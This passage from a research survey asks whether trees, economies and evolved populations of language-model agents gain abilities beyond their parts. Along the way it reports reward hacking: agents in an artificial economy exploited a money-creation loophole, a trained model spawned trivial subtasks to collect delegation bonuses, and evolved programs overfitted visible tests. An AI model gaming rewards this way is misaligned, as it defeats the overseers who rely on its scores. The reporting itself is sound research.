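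The run is very strong evidence that a system can be more reliable than its parts and finish far longer tasks than they can. It gives no evidence of a new kind of ability, because any copy could make almost any single move. The system made a million of them in a row, which is a very clear case of accumulated competence. The process was also shallow despite its length, with only one level of delegation and votes held one after another.

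### What a vote cannot supply

The second condition failed when Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two equal rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. They also supplied the strategy and held a vote on each move. The model finished 76 per cent of its runs with 11 pieces a side, 16 per cent with 12 and none with 13, although the 13-piece puzzle takes only 195 moves. It was almost always right on most moves, but on a few it chose the same wrong move more than half the time, so extra votes on those moves made the wrong answer more likely to win.

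Pushkin and Abbé got past the obstacle by having each copy play eight moves ahead when the first votes disagreed. This often exposed the mistake, and the program combined the votes from overlapping sequences. With this method, o4-mini finished 76 per cent of its runs with 13 pieces a side. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models make errors on largely different moves, so mixing models should help too.

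A majority vote can discard a right answer given by one of the voters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. Models that got a question wrong usually picked the same wrong option.

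A check can identify a right answer that would lose a majority vote. Aksu shows that a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a fixed ratio, the rate at which it accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Suppose only one leaf in ten finds the right answer, so the odds are 1 to 9. A test that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 1 per cent of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 90, so an answer that passes is right about 91 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the same leaves could easily choose a common wrong answer. This calculation holds only if the check's errors are independent of the leaves' errors, and a copy of the same model may well accept mistakes it would have made itself. A program that verifies proofs doesn't have this problem. But no check can help if no leaf ever finds the right answer, because the odds start at zero.

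Depth can therefore make weak answers reliable if messages are passed on accurately and the errors differ enough. But a tree of votes can only return an answer that at least one of its leaves gave. A tree that divides the work can return a new answer, because its root combines different pieces, as the Hanoi program built a solution from single moves. Any new ability then lies in the rule for dividing the work and combining the results, and people wrote that rule for the Hanoi run.

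## Can selection build a function that was never programmed?

Selection might be able to produce a rule for dividing the work without anyone writing it. To test that, experimenters need to know exactly what they put into a system and run a control that leaves one ingredient out. Evolution experiments on very simple programs come closest to meeting these conditions. Language models make the question harder to answer because they already contain so much knowledge.

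### A logic function that evolved in steps

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida, a platform on which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. Each population started as 3,600 copies of a program with 50 instructions. Fifteen of those instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors occasionally replaced, added or deleted an instruction. A program that output the correct result of any of nine logic functions ran faster, so it reproduced faster.

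The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions that move the data in the right order. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. Performing one of the simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

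EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions were rewarded. When only EQU was rewarded, it evolved in none of 50, although these populations tried more programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). The team also set up 36 environments in which one or two of the simpler functions earned nothing, with ten populations in each. EQU evolved in 124 of those 360 populations and at least once in every environment, which suggests that its evolution depended on rewards for some simpler functions but not on any particular one.

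In one population, the researchers traced every mutation in the lineage that led to EQU. A single mutation completed the function at the 111th step, in a program of 60 instructions. Disabling any one of 35 of those instructions eliminated EQU, and 22 of the 35 were also needed for simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU appeared had knocked out a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half, so a procedure that kept only improvements would have discarded this lineage. Yet EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that earlier mutation.

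EQU is a small but real case of a whole gaining an ability that its parts lack. No instruction compares strings, and nobody wrote the program that does. But the experimenters had chosen to reward EQU, so only the mechanism was new, and they also rewarded the intermediate steps. Lenski and colleagues expected the complaint that they had "stacked the deck", and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. That is a good answer about biology, but it leaves open who will supply the intermediates for a process tree. Simon's burglar could open the safe only because the dials clicked at the right settings, and in Avida the researchers provided similar feedback by rewarding simpler functions.

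*Computational Life* describes a soup of random programs in which copying arose even though no function was rewarded. Copying is therefore a better example than EQU of a function that nobody specified. But it is weaker evidence of what selection can build, because selection acts on things that reproduce, and no program in the soup could reproduce until the first copier appeared.

### When selection produces nested structure

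Selection can build a function without dividing it into neat parts. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) studied when selection produces a hierarchy, meaning modules made of smaller modules. They evolved small neural networks on a problem with eight input bits and an obvious hierarchical solution. That solution combines the bits in four pairs with AND, combines the four results in two pairs with XOR (true when exactly one input is true), and combines the last two with AND. The score depended only on the network's final answers for all 256 possible inputs, so a network could also solve the problem in other ways.

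When selection rewarded only performance, the networks tended to mix all the inputs together in the first layer and did not become hierarchical. When selection also favoured networks with fewer connections, they became hierarchical and modular, and many contained neurons that computed the intermediate ANDs and XORs. Both groups reached similar final scores, but the second took fewer generations.

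Hierarchy might have been a by-product of modularity, so the team ran a control that penalised connections and also selected against modularity. These networks were no more modular than the ones selected for performance alone, but they were still more hierarchical and adapted faster when the problem changed. The hierarchy seems to be partly statistical, because among thousands of random networks that had never evolved, those with few connections also tended to be hierarchical. Mengistu and colleagues concede that having few connections might explain some or all of the faster adaptation.

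Changing goals can have a similar effect. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved networks while switching between goals that shared subproblems, and the networks developed modules for those subproblems. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules can also evolve without fluctuating goals. If one genome must produce new patterns of gene activity under some conditions while keeping its old patterns under others, separate modules stop the two from interfering with each other.

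These networks are tiny, so they are only a rough guide to trees of language models. Still, they suggest that a hierarchical task is not enough to produce a hierarchical solver. If messages carry no penalty and the task never changes, selection may produce any structure that scores well, however tangled. A developer who wants a clear division of labour might do better to penalize messages, or to vary the tasks while keeping their subtasks the same.

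### Paying the parts

Avida rewarded whole programs, so nobody had to work out which instruction deserved the credit. That problem does arise in a system of separate processes. If the Portugal trip turns out well, we can't tell from the score at the root whether the flight process helped or was merely present.

One solution is to let the parts pay one another. The computer scientist John Holland tried this in the 1980s with classifier systems, populations of simple condition-and-action rules. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, write that these systems never formed chains of rules that solved interesting problems. They blame unclear ownership, because many rules are active at once and usually share the reward, so a rule can profit by being active when the reward arrives even if its action does harm.

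Their own system, Hayek, is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Its agents are small programs with money, and they hold an auction before every move. The highest bidder pays the winner of the previous auction, acts on the world, and keeps any reward along with the next winner's payment. Suppose A pays 20 to go first, B then bids 50, and C bids 80, finishes the task and collects 100. A and B each gain 30 and C gains 20, although only C's action triggered the reward. If D can do C's job, it can bid 90 and still profit, and B then earns 10 more. Competition pushes each bid towards the real value of the position the bidder is buying.

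Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, and agents that lose their starting capital disappear. At any moment one agent owns the whole world, all sales are voluntary, and every payment goes to another agent. Under these rules, a new agent can make money from sensible competitors only by increasing the system's total earnings.

Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The agents had to copy the first stack onto the second by moving one block at a time, with only two other stacks for storage, and then declare the job done. The reward came only at the end. After about a week of training, the best run solved almost 90 per cent of problems with 200-block targets. The other methods the researchers tried failed above eight blocks.

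The population had divided into three kinds of agent that no one had designed. "Cleaners" removed wrong blocks, about a thousand "stackers" each tried a different way to add right ones, and "closers" declared the job finished. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence on a large problem and, as in Avida, the parts together did something that none could do alone.

The payments partly replace the list of rewards that Lenski's team had to write. An agent that clears away wrong blocks earns nothing from the puzzle, but a stacking agent will pay for the position it leaves. An earlier version, described in Baum's *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), solved problems of any size when rewarded for partial progress. The later system did without those rewards but still had help, because the problems started at one block and grew only as Hayek improved, and the agents could call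 a ready-made function that counted the correct blocks. Without that function, Hayek managed about 50 blocks. With an extra instruction that made evolution smoother, it rediscovered the function exactly, but computing it was so slow that a week's training reached only 20 blocks.

The accounting has to be strict. When Baum and Durdanovic left a way to create money, the agents exploited it instead of solving the puzzle. When money leaked out too quickly, the economy collapsed into more or less random agents. Even choosing the winner by a bid-weighted lottery, instead of by highest bid, kept the system below seven blocks.

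Even with strict accounting, Hayek learned to solve only about half of a Rubik's cube before it stopped improving. Later moves have to make progress without undoing what is already right, which takes longer and longer pieces of code, and half of such a piece is useless. Prices can pass credit back to a useful step only after some agent has found it.

### The same economy with language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt this economy with language models. All agents run the same frozen model (one whose weights never change) and differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. The model writes variations on the prompts of rich agents and corrected versions of the prompts of bankrupt ones.

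Their best-known result is on a competition mathematics test. A population of planners, executors and verifiers, each limited to short outputs, improved from 15.9 per cent to an average of 43.9, and to 57.0 in the best run. The same model working alone without restrictions has an official score of 51.9. A typical population therefore regained about three-quarters of the score lost to the restrictions, and did worse than one unrestricted copy.

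The ablations on a test of financial research are more informative:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% |
| Without copying successful agents | 33.5% |
| Without replacing failed agents | 26.0% |
| One agent with every tool | 45.0% |

The auctions, which made the original Hayek work, add only 4.5 points here. Most of the gain depends on keeping good prompts and rewriting bad ones. This is selection, but the model that rewrites a failed prompt can use information about why it failed, whereas mutations in Avida are random.

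In another test, the agents looked for efficient ways to run a neural network on a chip. They repeatedly arrived at a pattern engineers already knew was effective, although neither the prompts nor the reward specified it. Qi and colleagues count this as a discovery by market selection. But the pattern may have been in the underlying model's training data, and the experiment can't rule that out.

### Evolving programs that a model proposes

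AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies selection to programs instead of prompts. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model alters some of the better programs in a population, an evaluator that the user usually supplies scores the results, and the loop repeats. AlphaEvolve has produced new mathematical constructions and new results on how hard some problems are to solve even approximately, including a version of the travelling salesman problem. An open system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

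Nobody programmed these functions, in the sense that nobody wrote the winning code. People still do a lot of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that steered AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Lenski's list of rewards has a counterpart here too.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of four similar frameworks on 16 tasks in mathematics and programming. The most common kind of edit only adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise the score but were less common. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the search.

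The best program in a run was typically only four edits from the starting program on programming tasks, and six on mathematical ones. In Avida, the first program to perform EQU was between 51 and 721 mutational steps from its ancestor. But a language model can rewrite a whole program in one step, while most Avida mutations change a single instruction. This suggests that selection in Avida had to build the function piece by piece, whereas a language model can produce most of a solution at once, leaving selection to keep it.

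Pelleriti and colleagues also cite work by Gideoni and others in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems. This would make sense if the quality of the proposals mattered more than the search. Similarly, in the soup, Knierim and colleagues sped up random sampling about 300-fold by using a better mix of bytes. Training a model on human code improves its proposals in much the same way.

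Selection also builds whatever the score measures, which may not be what the user wanted. When Pelleriti's team rescored programming-contest programs on hidden tests, two of the four frameworks had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems. On one problem, one framework gained about 1,600 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost about as many even though its visible score had risen.

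### Agents that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, a frozen language model with two simple tools. At each step, it picks an agent from an archive, and a second model reads the records of that agent's failures and suggests an improvement. The agent then edits its own code to make the improvement. The new version enters the archive if it can still edit code, whatever its test score.

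The rule for picking a parent balances success against neglect. An agent's weight is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + *n*)

where *a* is its score as a fraction and *n* is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves 20 per cent of tasks and has no offspring gets about the same weight as one that solves 50 per cent and already has ten. Poor agents therefore keep some chance of founding a successful line. The line that led to the best agent did pass through two versions that scored worse than their parents, much as the line to EQU passed through a harmful mutation.

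After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and from 14 to 38 per cent on 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
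|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row is the closest thing to a control without selection. The same models propose changes, and the changes pile up, but the system never uses the scores to decide what to keep. Almost the whole gain disappears, so good proposals were not enough in this case, and selection accounted for a large part of the gain. Self-modification accounts for a smaller part, since the score still reached 39 per cent when the original agent made all the edits.

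The compared runs didn't use equal compute. One full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, against about $10,000 for a run without the archive or without self-modification. The comparison also lacks a control in which the model proposes 80 separate changes to the starting agent and only the best is kept. If the best agent from that control reached 50 per cent, selection would matter only for picking the best of many independent changes. If it fell far short, the gain would depend on building one change on another, as EQU did.

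The size of the system's improvement is more surprising than the features it evolved. The new agents could view part of a file and replace a single passage, while the first agent had to handle whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and used another model to choose the best. Human engineers had already built such features, and repeating and checking is accumulated competence by definition. Because the model was frozen, the gains came from better use of abilities it already had.

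Swapping in other models gave mixed results. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0 per cent of tasks with the starting agent and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one. On Polyglot, its score rose only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 32.0 to 33.3. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but on Polyglot the evolved agent seems mainly to have fixed problems that the original, weaker model had with the starting agent's tools.

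Newer systems extend selection to things that the Darwin Gödel Machine left fixed. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rates an agent by all its descendants, since an agent with a mediocre score may still produce excellent offspring. Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that it achieved gains in several domains. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) evolves groups that share their experience. It scored 50 per cent on Qi and colleagues' financial test, a little below the economy's average.

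Baum and Durdanovic had tried something like Hyperagents a quarter of a century earlier. They let some of Hayek's agents specialise in creating other agents, and paid them a share of their offspring's profits. Some learned to do it well, and the system performed 30 to 50 per cent better than a control that replaced each agent they created with a random mutant. But the creators used so much computing time that the system did no better than the simpler version of Hayek. A language model is far better at creating agents, but it already had that ability before selection began. To measure what selection adds, experimenters would have to hold the model and the total computation fixed and vary only what the system keeps.

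## What language-model agents learn when they are trained to delegate to copies of themselves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and the economies of language-model agents, the models were frozen, so selection could change only the prompts and programs around them. Reinforcement learning can change the model itself. Several teams have used it to train a model to delegate to copies of itself. This is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether a tree of copies gains abilities under selection. Earlier experiments with untrained trees show how much the models had to learn.

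### Trees without training

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, wrapped a program around an unmodified language model. The program stores a long document as a variable in a Python environment instead of putting it in the context window of the root, the top-level model. The root is given only the document's length, its opening words and a note on how to reach the rest. It then writes code that cuts the document into pieces and calls a model on each one. A loop of a few lines can start thousands of calls, whereas an agent that has to write out every instruction in words can delegate only a few.

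Zhang and colleagues varied how many levels of delegation they allowed. With none, the root could run code but could not call another model. With one, it could call models that could not delegate, and with two or three, those models could delegate as well. In the GPT-5 trees, the root was GPT-5 and every process below it was the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table gives average scores out of 100 over four tests on long inputs, with a separate column for the test that requires comparing every pair of entries in a list.

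| Levels allowed | GPT-5, all four tests | GPT-5, pairs test only | Qwen3-Coder, all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 44 | 43 |
| 1 | 67 | 58 | 43 |
| 2 | 70 | 66 | 42 |
| 3 | 71 | 76 | 41 |

Almost all of GPT-5's gain beyond the first level came from the pairs test, which has only 20 questions. On the other three tests together, three levels did no better than one. Qwen3-Coder did slightly worse with more levels. It often wrote code with syntax errors, and children that write their own code have more chances to make them.

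In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the experiment with two other models. A second level of delegation lowered the score in three of four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. DeepSeek v3.2 took less than 4 seconds to find one phrase in a long text by itself and 345 seconds with two levels, and its accuracy fell from 100 to 70 per cent. When asked for the "magic numbers" in the text, the tree gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. Each condition had only 20 questions and a single run, so differences of five or ten points could be due to chance, but the delays are too large for that.

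The child agents' capabilities may matter as much as the depth of the delegation tree. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gave every child agent its own tools for files, search and code. With this setup, GPT-5 scored 81 per cent on a long-document test, against 72 per cent for a single coding agent with the same model.

None of these models had been trained to delegate, but a little training seems to help. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 records of a larger model running such a tree, and its scores rose by a median of 28 per cent.

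### Paying each process

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that models trained to start and coordinate copies of themselves would replace the hand-written prompts then used to assign each agent's role. Gandhi and colleagues' method, Recursive Agent Optimization, trains a model this way.

As in Baum and Durdanovic's economy of agents, the hard part is deciding which process deserves the credit. Gandhi and colleagues give each process its own reward:

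reward = own success + λ × (share of its children that succeeded)

A program scores success from 0 to 1 where possible, and otherwise another language model does. λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. If λ is 0.4 and the root plans a good trip but one of its three children fails, the root earns 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. A leaf has no children, so it can earn at most 1.

The bonus depends on the share of children that succeed because the model can exploit a bonus for each success. When Gandhi and colleagues tried that, the model learned to launch more and more copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Training slowed, and after about 40 steps the success rate on the real tasks collapsed. With λ at 0.4, three trivial successes earn 1.2, more than the reward for solving the task itself. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026)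 lists a similar failure, "pseudo-parallelism", among those that recur in such systems.

Rewarding the share removes the reason to launch many children, but a parent can still get the whole bonus by launching a single child on a trivial task. Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus only on their document task, to get training started. They set λ to zero in their main crafting and web-research experiments.

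Deep trees also contain far more leaves than roots. In a tree with one root, five children and thirty grandchildren, the model would learn mostly from the grandchildren's work. The remedy is to give each process at depth *d* the weight

*w* = *N* ÷ ((*D* + 1) × *N*ᵈ)

where *N* is the number of processes in the batch, *N*ᵈ the number at that depth, and *D* the greatest depth. In this example, the root has a weight of 12, each child 2.4 and each grandchild 0.4, so every level counts for 12 in total.

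Both devices improved performance on medium-difficulty crafting tasks. After 100 training steps, the model succeeded 89 per cent of the time with both, 79 per cent when every process received the root's score, 75 per cent without the weighting, and 61 per cent with neither. Separate rewards probably help because subtasks are usually easier than the task they came from, so the model can learn from succeeding at some of them while the root is still failing.

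### Harder recipes and deeper trees

The clearest results come from a game modelled on Minecraft, in which an agent makes a target item from ingredients that it may have to make first. A beehive, for example, requires planks, which are made from logs. Gandhi and colleagues generated artificial items and recipes, and set the difficulty by the number of layers in the recipe: two or three for easy tasks, four to six for medium, and seven to nine for hard. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on medium tasks, once as a single agent and once as a tree of agents.

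| Tasks | Single agent | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 100% |
| Medium | 87% | 98% |
| Hard | 20% | 88% |

Training capped the depth of the tree at six, but the test allowed twelve, and on the hard tasks the model used deeper trees than it ever had in training. The single agent's context window was large enough for every task and it could take up to 20,000 steps, so lack of room doesn't explain its failures. Even when Gandhi and colleagues gave it 25 attempts at each hard task, it solved only 48 per cent of the tasks at least once. On the hard tasks that both solved, the tree took 694 steps on average and the single agent 252, but the tree finished in less than half the time because many of its child agents worked in parallel.

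Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, offer an explanation for why a tree of agents might extend to harder tasks so much better than a single agent that nearly matches it on familiar ones. A single agent writes all its working into one growing text, so it can learn to rely on patterns unrelated to the current subproblem. For instance, if an intermediate result that is still visible happens to equal the final answer in all the training problems, the model can learn to copy it. This shortcut fails on problems where the two differ, and a child that sees only its own subproblem cannot use it.

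Yang and colleagues proved that a model that reads everything can represent the right rule with little overhead. In their experiments, such a model matched the recursive one on problems like those in training, given enough data. Its accuracy collapsed on problems only modestly longer, while the recursive model stayed accurate. The crafting results show a similar pattern, although they didn't test the crafting agents.

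Their argument assumes that the right answer to a subproblem depends on nothing outside its description. The hotel search in the Portugal trip breaks this assumption unless the root includes the exact nights in the description. Crafting comes much closer to satisfying it and is also unusually easy to divide. An agent can look up the recipe to find the ingredients, and getting each ingredient is a smaller task of the same kind.

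The prompt also helped, because it "highly recommended" delegating intermediate ingredients and suggested allowing a child agent eight to ten steps for each layer of its recipe. The model mainly had to learn to reliably look up the recipe, delegate what was missing and combine the results, a procedure that works for nine layers as well as for five.

The crafting results are therefore strong evidence that training can produce trees of agents that solve much longer tasks than they practised on. They go further than the million-move run on the Towers of Hanoi because the model chose when to delegate and how deep to go, whereas people fixed the division of work in advance for the Hanoi run. They are weak evidence of a new kind of ability, since each agent did much the same thing as its parent on a smaller scale. The agents at the bottom of a tree may also have become better at crafting. Because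 the single agent used for comparison was trained separately, we can't tell how much of the gain came from delegating.

### Documents and the web

On the long game transcripts, the tree averaged 0.32 out of 1 and the single agent averaged 0.20. Almost every successful tree had just one level of delegation. For a while in training, the root agent printed the whole transcript into its own context window and ran out of room, but it soon went back to delegating chunks.

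This comparison favours the tree because the single agent never practised reading a full transcript during training. Gandhi and colleagues trained both agents with a context window too small for any of the transcripts, so the single agent learned to search for keywords instead. At test time they gave both agents a window of 256,000 tokens, which was big enough for the transcripts.

Questions in the web-research task required a chain of searches, such as identifying a legend from clues about a historical ruler and then finding the year of a film based on it. The tree answered 20 of the 50 questions and the single agent answered 12. Each search usually depended on the one before, so the tree could run only 1.6 per cent of its delegated subtasks in parallel, compared with 84 per cent in the crafting task. On questions that both answered, the tree took 121 steps and the single agent took 5. Gandhi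 and colleagues write that the single agent learned only simple, short strategies on this task, so much of the tree's advantage may come from searching for longer.

Such differences in effort make it essential to compare systems at matched compute, especially since *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found only a small gain from extra agents using several times as much compute. Delegation has less to offer on easy tasks. When the task was to find one relevant email in an inbox, the tree learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

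Gandhi and colleagues trained a separate model for each domain, and most of their subtasks resembled smaller versions of the parent task. They list both as areas for future work. A travel planner has to delegate very different jobs, such as searching for flights, checking a budget and writing an itinerary. It is unknown whether a model that learned to delegate crafting tasks would do any better at this.

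### Trees that judge their own subtasks

A parent that invents a subtask also has to check whether the child did it properly, and often no program can do this. Lyu and colleagues train the model to make this judgement itself. Before a child starts, its parent writes a short list of weighted criteria, so it can't adjust them to fit the result. For the hotel process, these might be that the nights match the itinerary (0.5), that the price fits the budget (0.3) and that the hotels are central (0.2). Another copy of the model then scores the child's work on each criterion. If the scores are 1, 1 and 0.5, the child gets 0.9. A child that never finishes gets 0.

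A model that grades the work of its own copies could learn to set criteria that any work would meet. To prevent this, Lyu and colleagues run several attempts at the same subtask, use a program or an outside model to check which ones succeeded, and reward criteria that score the successes above the failures. If the root succeeds, they also reward each delegation according to the share of the tree's leaves that end up below the new child. In a large tree, delegating one trivial subtask therefore earns almost no reward, which closes the loophole in the earlier bonus.

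They tested a model with 4 billion parameters on the crafting game, with an added "extreme" level, and on a text game in which agents must share resources and coordinate tasks that depend on one another. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version solved.

| Version | Crafting, hard | Crafting, extreme | Coordination, hard | Coordination, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained single agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
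| Untrained tree | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree trained by Gandhi and colleagues' method | 70 | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| Tree trained to judge its subtasks | 79 | 6 | 54 | 23 |

Letting the untrained model delegate raised its average by only three or four points on each game, so the trees' success on hard tasks depended on training. The single agent's zeros are weaker evidence, because Lyu and colleagues allowed each agent 20 steps, and Gandhi and colleagues' single agent had needed about 250 on the hard crafting tasks it shared with the tree.

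Success also fell steeply between hard and extreme tasks. The self-judging tree solved 98 per cent of medium crafting tasks and 79 per cent of hard ones, but only 6 per cent of extreme ones. This may be partly because these trees could have at most three levels of delegation.

Learning to write good criteria also improved the model's solving. The average score on the coordination game rose from 51 to 60 per cent before Lyu and colleagues added the reward for delegation. On crafting, the average rose from 72 to 75 per cent, little more than the variation between runs. The trained model could also choose the better of two attempts at a subtask about as well as a much larger outside model, while the untrained model's choices brought no improvement. The same weights do the judging, solving and delegating, so an improvement in one can spread to the others.

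*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same credit problem in web research, with one level of delegation and no bonus for delegating. During training, a judge that could see the correct answer labelled each child's report helpful, neutral or harmful. The training method didn't penalise helpful reports when the team failed or reward harmful ones when it succeeded. On one benchmark, accuracy was 2.5 points higher than when all the children shared the team's score, and the longest chain of steps was about a quarter shorter. The reward didn't include speed, so the more efficient division of work seems to be a side effect of more accurate credit.

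### Arguments inside a single agent

All these systems gave the model a way to start copies of itself. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examines how rewarding correct answers affects models that have no way to do this. The team includes Evans and Agüera y Arcas, who argue that intelligence has always been social.

One study compared the written reasoning of models trained to think before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, with that of similar models without this training, on 8,262 problems. Another language model counted conversation-like moves, such as asking and answering a question, changing perspective or disagreeing. At similar lengths, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to include a question and answer, and 21 points more likely to include a change of perspective.

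Kim and colleagues tested whether such moves help by strengthening a pattern of activity inside a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The pattern accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened it while the model solved number puzzles, such as using arithmetic to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. But the model also checked its results and backtracked more often, so the gain may come more from checking than from anything social. Conversational patterns chosen at random improved accuracy by only about four points more than non-conversational ones.

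The team then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on these puzzles, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent. Questions and disagreements became more common although the training didn't reward them, and by step 120 the reasoning read like two characters working together who called themselves "we". Changes of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined. Attempts to reconcile the different views hardly increased.

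In another experiment, some models first practised on written dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the models trained on dialogues solved about 38 per cent of puzzles, compared with 28 per cent for those trained on monologues. With a different small model, the figures were 40 and 18 per cent after 150 steps. However, dialogues may mainly speed up learning, because the model in the first comparison eventually reached the same accuracy without practising on them.

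Selection for accuracy can thus strengthen a form of organisation that nobody asked for. But the text that language models learn from is full of arguments and conversations, so the training may have drawn out a pattern the models had already learned. The voices in these imagined societies share one context and can answer one another, as members of a real group do, while the children in a process tree usually work apart. Agüera y Arcas thinks such interaction made social animals clever, but sharing a context means the voices lack the isolation that, according to Yang and colleagues, helps a tree handle problems longer than any it was trained on.

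## Do many agents outperform one agent given the same resources?

The trained trees often took many more steps than the single agents they beat. To learn whether dividing work among agents helps in itself, experimenters have to give one agent the same resources as the whole group.

### Why the budgets have to match

A system that does more work usually gets better results, however it is organised. Snorkel AI quotes a blog post in which Anthropic analysed performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The number of tokens used accounted for 80 per cent of the variation. Anthropic concluded that teams of agents help mainly because they use enough tokens to get the job done.

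"The same resources" could mean equal tokens or equal time. Three agents working in parallel for an hour use about as many tokens as one agent working for three hours, so a comparison at equal time lets the team do three times the work. A comparison at equal tokens ignores the two hours the team saves, but it is the better test of whether a team has an ability that one agent lacks, because speed is a separate benefit.

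Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford University applied this standard to questions that require linking several facts. They tested three families of models and five kinds of team, with budgets from 100 to 10,000 tokens of reasoning, according to *Stanford Refutes Multi-Agent AI*. Next Gen Operator's *When one agent beats your multi-agent system* (2026) reports that the single agent matched or beat the teams, and that most of the extra agents only moved the same information around. This fits Liu and colleagues' proof that a root that reads everything can do at least as well as one that reads summaries. Splitting the work can still help when a long context makes a single agent less accurate, as it did in Anchan and Sen's bookkeeping task.

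A team and a single agent given the same reasoning budget may not do the same amount of reasoning. Tran and Kiela found that Google's interface for Gemini 2.5 didn't reliably enforce the limit on reasoning, and that teams produced more visible reasoning than single agents under the same nominal limit.

### One agent against four kinds of team

The largest controlled comparison comes from Yubin Kim's team at Google and MIT, a different group from the one that studied arguments inside a single model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which newer models have since overtaken, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

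- Independent: three agents work without contact, and another process joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Centralised: a coordinator divides the task among three agents and checks their work over several rounds.
- Decentralised: three agents debate with one another.
- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the agents, who can also exchange messages directly.

The centralised team is a process tree with one level of delegation. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved for three of the five arrangements.

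| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Software faults | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Relative to a single agent, the results range from a gain of 80.8 per cent for centralised teams on financial research to a loss of 70 per cent for independent teams on crafting. The average change across all teams and tasks was almost zero (−0.3 per cent).

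Financial research is easy to divide among agents. One can study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. But the independent team, which had no coordinator, gained about 20 of the 28 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from having three agents work on the question and only about eight points came from coordinating them.

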